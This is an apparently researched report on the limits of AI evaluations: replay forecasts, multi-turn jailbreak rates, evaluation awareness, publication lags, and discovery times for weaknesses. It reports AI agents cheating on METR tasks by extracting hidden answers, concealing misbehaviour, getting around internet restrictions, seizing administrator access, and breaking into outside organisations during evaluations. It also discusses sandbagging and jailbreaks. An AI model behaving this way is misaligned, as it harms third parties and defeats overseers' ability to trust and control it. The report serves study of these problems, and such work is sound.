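The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the real product, and OpenAI can reduce those differences.

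Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay could reveal a weakness earlier. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later detected it by running its audit on simulated conversations with that model, so the company could have known before release. But this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI already knew about it when it ran the audit.

Tests before release can still miss very rare failures. Before the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three gives the same figure for 100,000 conversations with no failures. At 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below that threshold could happen almost 3,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million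 conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million. By the formula above, the chance that it appears is just under 10%.

Outside testers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, and more testing time wouldn't change that. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. This makes public chats useful for forecasting behavior in ordinary chat, but nobody has shown that they work for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

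### Conditions that the tests leave out

Even a large number of tests can miss a common failure if they all leave out the conditions that cause it. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 13 November 2026) describes a safety evaluation as basically a check of whether a model did the right thing given a specific input. In many evaluations, that input is a single message. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's objection that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate.

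Attacks spread over a conversation can succeed much more often than attacks in a single message. The security company Cisco tested both kinds on 15 models from five developers. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and conversation attacks between 8% and 88%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about nine times as high in conversations, at nearly 25%, and the rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 73%, compared with about 18% for single messages. Anthropic's Claude models resisted single-message attacks best, with success rates in the low single digits, but conversation attacks on them succeeded 11% to 16% of the time.

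Some of this gap exists because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of being harmful, five replies would give a 14% chance of at least one harmful reply. Real attackers also adapt to what the model says, so later replies may be riskier than the first. But Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than with single messages, and one of them had the lowest failure rate in conversations of any model tested. A buyer therefore can't estimate a model's conversation score by multiplying its single-message score by a standard factor. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in showing that models need protection, but that doesn't explain why the two tests rank the models differently.

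Single-message tests can also miss weaknesses in AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes tests of agents at the Swiss university EPFL, using 176 harmful scenarios. Some models completed about twice as many harmful tasks when the attacker built up to the goal over several messages as they did in existing single-message tests.

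More time would help testers cover such cases, but automation may help more. An AI model can play the attacker in thousands of conversations at once, and testers can set up this attacker model before they get access to the unreleased model.

Tool use is harder to reproduce in a test than conversation. An agent working on software may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on the state of files, accounts and websites at that moment. Williams and colleagues write that a simulation may be wrong about how the outside world would respond, but that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm during the test that the test is supposed to predict.

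OpenAI partly solves this by having another model imitate the tools. That model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results, and read-only connections to some services. A GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the model lacked this extra information, and in 49.5% when it had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The data came from OpenAI employees' coding work, and few outsiders could build anything comparable.

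Concern about harm during testing has already made some tests less realistic. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations in which models had internet access. This makes testing safer, but the developer learns less about what a model does online.

Some behaviour appears only when several agents work together. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had found relevant incidents by monitoring internal use. *How we measure alignment* reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 system cards include tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Once a developer knows about a problem, it can write a test and use it on every later model, but that test comes too late for the first model with the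 problem.

Some tests are run under the right conditions but measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, although it fails a person in crisis who needs support. Repeating the test for another month would produce the same misleading score.

### Abilities that people discover after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better instructions, tools and extra training. It expressed the gain from each technique as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques this increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. The survey compared published benchmark results without running new experiments, and models have changed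 greatly since.

If METR had not improved its scaffold for o1-preview in 2024, the first users to make similar improvements would have found abilities that the evaluation had missed.

The same problem affects expert trials. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of trials in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding biological and chemical tasks. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also ran into significant practical problems, which Anthropic says may have come from particular products and tools rather than the model's abilities. If so, better tools could raise the scores without any change to the model. They may not fix its poor judgement, however. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz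 doubts that this kind of trial will reveal in advance when somebody finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses.

Developers could at least explain how much better they assume a model could perform than it did in their tests. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic underestimate their models because their tests don't bring out the models' best performance. It also criticizes the companies for usually not explaining why results that often look strong should count as evidence of safety. System cards have become longer since the post appeared in June 2025, but Mowshowitz still asks what higher score in the biological trials for Mythos 5.2 would have crossed Anthropic's threshold.

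A few more weeks would let testers try more tools and prompts, and the o1-preview case suggests that the first improvements can come quickly. But testing before release can't cover techniques that people invent a year later, so a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs an expiry date or a retest. For an open-weight model, a retest may come too late to help, because somebody may already have trained a downloaded copy further.

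### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of this problem.

Ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, depending on the kind of test, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as questions phrased as in an exam. Some of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because the users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

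A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. In OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of conversations in real use. When it continued real conversations in a replay, the rate was close to that in real use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether more realistic simulations would solve the problem. They collected records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An AI model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers reran the tasks in a simulation where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and produced the tool results. They then showed models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely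 to be a test.

The simulation was convincing for ordinary programming work. Most models did worse than chance (50%) at telling it from real use, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The researchers then used the same simulation for their safety test, in which a model working inside an AI company has an opportunity to sabotage safety research. This time the models could tell the test from real use much more reliably, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high. Souly and colleagues distinguish the realism of the surroundings, which testers can improve, from the nature of the task. The task may unavoidably reveal the test to some extent, because testing behaviour in a high-stakes situation requires creating such a situation, and models don't yet meet many of them in ordinary use.

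The tested version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI couldn't read its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't recognise the tests. All the records of real use came from one organisation's use of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers expect more capable models to recognise their tests more easily.

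In recent OpenAI research, models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Many people assume the opposite, that a model behaves better when it notices a test and so looks safer than it is. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so a test that models recognise can still help a developer compare two models, even if it mismeasures how often each one respects warnings.

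A more serious possibility is that a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model might do this because a human told it to or of its own accord, for instance to improve its chances of release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. The concern is plausible, but neither source describes a case where sandbagging led to the release of a dangerous model.

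A model that shows few faults in tests may have learned to hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer such faults. METR says ordinary tests before release can't settle whether a model is hiding faults, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

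A longer access window would let testers vary the scenarios and read more of a model's reasoning, if the developer shares it. But testers have to build realistic simulations beforehand and keep improving them as models get better at spotting flaws in them. UK AISI has improved and expanded its set of tests since it shared early results in November 2025, according to its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Whether the next test is informative depends more on this continuing work than on the number of days testers have with each new model.

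### Tests that the newest models have outgrown

METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't reliably measure its time horizon because the model cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
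| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and all three have problems. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and puts the result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that estimate's interval reaches 11,400 hours, or almost six years of full-time work.

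METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and did not reach the critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well have been right, but the outside evaluation depended partly on figures from the company whose model was being tested.

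Many widely used benchmarks are also saturated, meaning that the best models score so similarly that the differences mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 benchmarks, of which 29 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, which suggests that new benchmarks can become saturated quickly. The paper also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a small improvement in a score is real.

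A test can also lose its value when its questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then repeat answers it learned in training, so a high score no longer shows that it would respond safely to a new question.

METR would need longer tasks even if it had time to repair its existing ones. To measure how long a task takes a skilled person, a tester has to pay someone to do it. A 270-hour task would take that person almost seven weeks, which is longer than most disclosed access windows.

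### Changes after the tested version

Even an accurate test applies only to the version tested. For example, UK AISI tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that behaved slightly differently from the released model.

The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. The test may therefore have overstated what the released model can do. Overstating a model's capabilities is less dangerous than understating them, but it still gives readers the wrong figure.

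A model's settings can affect its safety as much as its training does. In Cisco's tests, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the time in conversations with reasoning off and about half as often with it on. Help Net Security reports that Cisco found no sign of such differences in any public benchmark or model card it had reviewed. Reasoning was off by default, so a test with it on would have measured a safer product than the one most users had.

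A model's behaviour continues to change after release. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over time and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. They can't say how much of this came from changes in what users asked, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during the same period. Whatever the cause, a rate measured before release may be out of date within weeks. An update can also introduce a new fault, as when a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

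A longer access window doesn't solve this, and can make it worse if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime. It helps testers more if the developer freezes the model before their final runs, or promptly tells them what it has changed so that they can repeat at least the automated tests on the new version within days.

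## How soon after release are weaknesses found?

People find some weaknesses within hours of a release and others only after months. Security companies reported ways past GPT-5's safeguards within a day of its release in August 2025. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January 2026, but Anthropic noticed only in August, six months after it had released the finished model. Ways past safeguards are easier to notice, because anybody with an account can make a forbidden request and read the answer at once. To notice that an AI agent did something harmful during a long run, somebody has to go through the record of that run.

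### GPT-5's first day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. A spokesperson said its own staff and outsiders had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model beforehand. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three security companies claimed that, within a day of its release, they had got the model to give detailed instructions for explosive devices. Two of them, NeuralTrust and SPLX, specialise in testing and protecting AI systems. The third, Tenable, sells software that finds weaknesses in its customers' computer systems.

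These companies gain customers when businesses worry about AI products, so they have a reason to publish quickly and in strong terms. OODA Loop's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports that NeuralTrust and SPLX both called GPT-5 unsafe for enterprise use. Tenable (2025) called its result concerning because OpenAI had described its new safety technology as significantly more sophisticated than the old. The reports can still be accurate, and OpenAI did not dispute them in the reply that SC Media quotes, which said that it was continually improving its safeguards.

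The safeguards failed, but the outputs were not very serious. NeuralTrust and Tenable obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail, a simple firebomb that people have long made without AI. Those instructions would have given an attacker little that was not already easy to find. SPLX obtained instructions for a bomb, according to OODA Loop.

SPLX also ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without a safety-related system prompt and 57.1% with a basic one. SPLX chose the scenarios, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter a failure. The higher score with a basic prompt suggests that a business using GPT-5 could remove part of the weakness by adding one.

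The 5,000 hours of red-teaming did not prevent this, but that is only as much time as 125 people work in a 40-hour week, or as 100,000 users put in if each spends three minutes trying to get past the safeguards. The reports also don't show that OpenAI's testers had missed the problem. GPT-5's system card included results from an academic jailbreak benchmark, on which the model did about as well as the older o3 and GPT-4o, so anyone who had got past those models' safeguards had reason to expect success with GPT-5.

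The companies had also done much of their work before GPT-5 came out. NeuralTrust used a method it already had, and Tenable used one similar to a known method. Red Hot Cyber's *GPT-5 Hacked in 24 Hours. Experts Find Surprising Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the same researchers took 24 hours with GPT-5, after taking two days with xAI's Grok 4. They may have started sooner or become more practised, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5 was the weaker model. A discovery lag of one day mostly measures how long a team takes to try its existing methods on a new product and write up the result.

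### How long experts need for a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, is a much bigger failure than a single forbidden answer. UK AISI's experts record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak that yields answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how two leading systems, released six months apart, handled requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Finding a weakness in the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That may be too generous, because UK AISI doesn't name the systems or say whether they came from the same developer, and two systems can't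 establish a trend. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The time taken to find weaknesses varies as much between subjects as between models. Xander Davies gives approximate times for several comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at UK AISI.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | AISI |
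| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

A model can look very robust in its system card even though people post harmful outputs on social media soon after its release. Davies attributes this to differences between subjects, since developers have put most of their effort into a narrow set of requests, chiefly about biological weapons. The GPT-5 reports fit this explanation because the companies asked about firebombs and explosives, but the reports are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would have withstood an attempt to get help with a biological weapon.

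Seven hours is one working day, so even a tester with one week of access has time to find a universal jailbreak before release. Davies says his team worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and helped find, report and fix a number of attacks. But finding one jailbreak doesn't show how many others exist, and the next person may find a different one.

Attackers may need more time to find weaknesses than UK AISI did. OpenAI supported the institute's work on biological safeguards by giving it prototypes of the safeguard systems, models with certain guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. Outsiders have none of these, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. But attackers far outnumber institute staff, and they can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

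We also can't assume that weaknesses will take longer to find as models become more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Benchmark scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements that have occurred to developers' investment in classifiers and special training.

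These times are for systems from 2024 and 2025, and automation may already have made them outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool could jailbreak a strong system with few hours of their own work.

More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement if outsiders can reproduce it, but refusal rates don't measure how many hours a determined expert would need to find a jailbreak.

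### Incidents that took longer to notice

Several incidents in 2026 took much longer to detect. In most of them, AI agents reached real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The table measures detection lag from the start of each event. For the Hugging Face incident, the lag runs until OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Evidence noticed | Disclosure | Detection lag | Were the models already public when the evidence was noticed? |
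|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third-party systems | January | August | September | At least 6 months | Yes, in the finished version, since 5 February |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Opus 4.7: yes. Mythos 5: selected organisations only. Internal research model: no |
| Gemini model in a test | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | Unclear | Unclear |
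| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Known to OpenAI in August | Government told on 10 September | 44 to 74 days | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | GPT-5.6 Sol: yes. Internal research model: no |
| Agents target real people and organisations in a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | August | Up to 3 days | GPT-5.6 Sol: yes. Mythos 5: selected organisations only |

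Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The company published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI says the activity behind the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not also interfered with OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to make the connection.

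Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, another alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut that service down, made changes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

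OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also cover the warning signs. So the nine days in the table apply only to the break-in. Someone at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents would get around their internet restrictions, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

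Anthropic found three incidents by searching its evaluation records after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day, though the records had existed since April. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

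That search still missed the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of runs that the search had left out, while collecting records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the discovery came at least 177 days after release. UK AISI and Apollo Research had both tested the model before its release, but Anthropic could not have told them about the break-in because it did not know of it.

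Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A fifth such incident in those records is therefore less likely, though Claude could have missed one. Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems it attacked as simulated.

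Anthropic also took time to understand what had happened. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, because a configuration error had left the test systems connected to the internet and the models had been told they were not connected. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. Its audits before release had not detected misbehaviour this severe. If the relevant weakness is the recklessness rather than the break-in that revealed it, Anthropic found it several weeks later than the table shows.

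OpenAI knew in August about the incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, at least 10 days later and 84 days after the incident. An affected organisation can't check its systems for damage until it notices the problem or somebody tells it.

### What a test after release found

UK AISI found its incident during planned testing of models already available, at least to selected customers. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

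According to the report, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. But these percentages are a poor estimate of how often each model would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

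UK AISI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to look for this behaviour, and says that live monitoring could have flagged the problem sooner. It also sometimes gave the agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by permitted means. Even so, the test revealed something about Mythos 5 that Anthropic's pre-release audits had not, though selected customers already had the model by then.

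These findings don't show that ordinary customers faced the same risk, because the models in Anthropic's incidents, like those in UK AISI's test, ran without the cyber safeguards of released products. Anthropic later tested those safeguards on the three incidents it had examined in depth. The classifiers of Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three, and those that guard its programming tools would have blocked two. Customers were using models with the same tendency, but with additional safeguards.

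On 23 October, 87 days after the alert, UK AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted this way, according to its list of posts. The unplanned finding had apparently already led it to test other models for the same behaviour. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### How quickly people find flaws in ordinary software

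New versions of software often go some time after release before anyone publicly discloses a vulnerability in them. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured this period, which they call the honeymoon, using up to a decade of data on popular operating systems, server programs and applications. The length of the honeymoon depended mainly on how familiar people were with the system, and much less on the quality of the code. Code reused from older versions contributed heavily to the number of vulnerabilities and to how quickly people found them.

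GPT-5 had almost no honeymoon before researchers found weaknesses, as this explanation would predict. They already knew how to talk to a chatbot and had methods that had worked on earlier models. Those methods play a similar role to knowledge of reused code in software, although nobody can point to the lines that GPT-5 shares with its predecessors.

Some software vulnerabilities remain hidden for years. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Half of these old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found. Reports of them became less frequent over time, so the old code was slowly becoming more secure.

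AI models rarely get that much time before a successor arrives. Suppose people discovered a model's weaknesses at a constant rate, with the same median of 2.6 years. They would find about 12% in the first six months and 23% in the first year. No one has measured such a rate for AI models, but if it were similar, a model could reach the end of its commercial life with most of its weaknesses still unknown, even if people kept testing it throughout.

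The comparison with software fails in other ways too. A software vulnerability is usually a particular mistake in the code, and correcting it leaves one fewer to find. Ozment and Schechter could therefore ask whether old code was running out of vulnerabilities. UK AISI's experience gives no sign that jailbreaks are running out, since it keeps finding universal ones despite better defences. Davies expects attackers to respond to each improvement with more sophisticated methods.

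Software researchers can also search earlier versions of the code to find when a mistake was introduced. A model's tendency to act recklessly can't be traced to a line of code, and it may appear in some runs and not in others. But a developer that keeps its old models can test them for a newly discovered problem. Anthropic tested models as far back as its Claude 4 series for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, and found that the behaviour had generally become less common over time. Released models had therefore shown some of this behaviour well before the incidents that drew attention to it, and Anthropic had described milder forms in earlier system cards.

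### The weaknesses that nobody has found

This section covers only weaknesses that somebody found and made public, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses, and people find four of them in the first 180 days, on days 1, 1, 2 and 30. The average discovery lag of those four is 8.5 days. The other six have gone undiscovered for 180 days, so the average for all ten must be more than 111 days. In practice, we couldn't calculate this, because nobody would know that the other six existed.

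Nobody knows how many weaknesses a new model has, so statisticians can't account for the ones that haven't been found yet. A medical study, by comparison, can include patients who are still alive when it closes because researchers know how many there are.

The reported timing also depends on who looks for weaknesses and what they choose to publish. A security company that gets past a new model's safeguards on the first day has a news story, while one that tries and fails usually doesn't. We know of three groups that succeeded with GPT-5, but we don't know how many tried.

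Whether the slow cases are found depends on which developers search their records. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing before release. The number of known incidents rose sharply within a few months, partly because companies had begun to look, so the rise doesn't show that agents suddenly became more dangerous in the summer of 2026. A developer with no reported incidents may have better-behaved models or better-isolated tests, or it may not have searched.

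## How long after release are evaluations published?

Developers publish most of their own results on the day a model comes out. METR's recent joint reports with developers also appear by then, but its measurements of other models can appear weeks or months later. Academic papers often appear several months, and sometimes years, after the release of the newest model they test.

A developer may learn of a result before release even if it is published long afterward. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results for GPT-5 six days before the release, and the report was public on release day. Publication lag mostly affects customers, regulators and other researchers, who can't act on a result until it is published.

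### What developers publish after release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, counted how often developers report results late. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared later, most of them by outsiders. They looked for information on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

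Developers published 1,302 of their 1,493 results (87%) at release and 191 (13%) later. Each result is an entry for one version of a model on one subject. A single report can contribute many results, so the share of reports that came late may differ from 13%.

Some of the delays were long. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without an accompanying report, and its own fairness results became available a year and a half later. Information about the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large (from the French developer Mistral) came out between six months and a year and a half after release.

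The true share of late results is probably higher than 13%. The researchers stopped searching in October 2025, so for a model released that summer, they could find only results published within a few months of release. If its developer publishes fairness results after a year and a half, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, the 13% figure won't include them.

The count also leaves out results that developers never publish, which may be the larger problem. Only 8% of the reports published at release mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. An employee of one AI company told the researchers that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

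The late results were generally more thorough than those published at release, although Reuel and colleagues call this observation preliminary because there were so few late results. A developer that publishes everything on the first day may be leaving out detail to publish sooner. But a fuller report a year later is of little use to readers who have already chosen a model.

These figures provide little information about tests for dangerous capabilities. The researchers left out reports that developers produced with METR, UK AISI or Apollo Research, because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. For those subjects, the main public source is usually the system card, and in 2025 three large developers published one late or not at all.

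Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, before the general release in June. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time).

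OpenAI published a system card with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Astra is its flagship, so we can't infer whether OpenAI now publishes cards for its non-flagship models. The 2025 cases are also too old to show how promptly Google and xAI publish today.

### METR's reports

METR lists 15 dated reports on particular models. It marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as done without any company's involvement. The list doesn't give the models' release dates, so the table uses the dates developers announced the models, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, where it uses the release date in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*.

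| Model | Release | METR's report | Publication lag in days | Developer involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | 14 March 2023 | 17 March 2023 | 3 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 22 October 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 101 | Yes |
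| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 57 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 12 February 2025 | 48 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 44 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 | Yes |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Several DeepSeek and Qwen models | Various | 27 June 2025 | No single lag | No |
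| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | −13 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 | Yes |

Until early April 2025, evaluators who worked with the developer didn't reliably publish faster. The eight joint entries up to then have a median lag of 48 days, and METR took 48 and 44 days to publish results for the two DeepSeek models it tested alone. Since mid-April 2025, all five joint entries have appeared on or before the day of release.

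The change is clearer for Anthropic than for OpenAI. METR published its report on OpenAI's o1-preview on the day of the model's release in September 2024, so lags for OpenAI's models were mixed from early on. For Anthropic's models, the lag fell from 132 days to 101, then 39, then zero. But the zero-day lag comes from a single report, published more than 17 months after the previous report on an Anthropic model.

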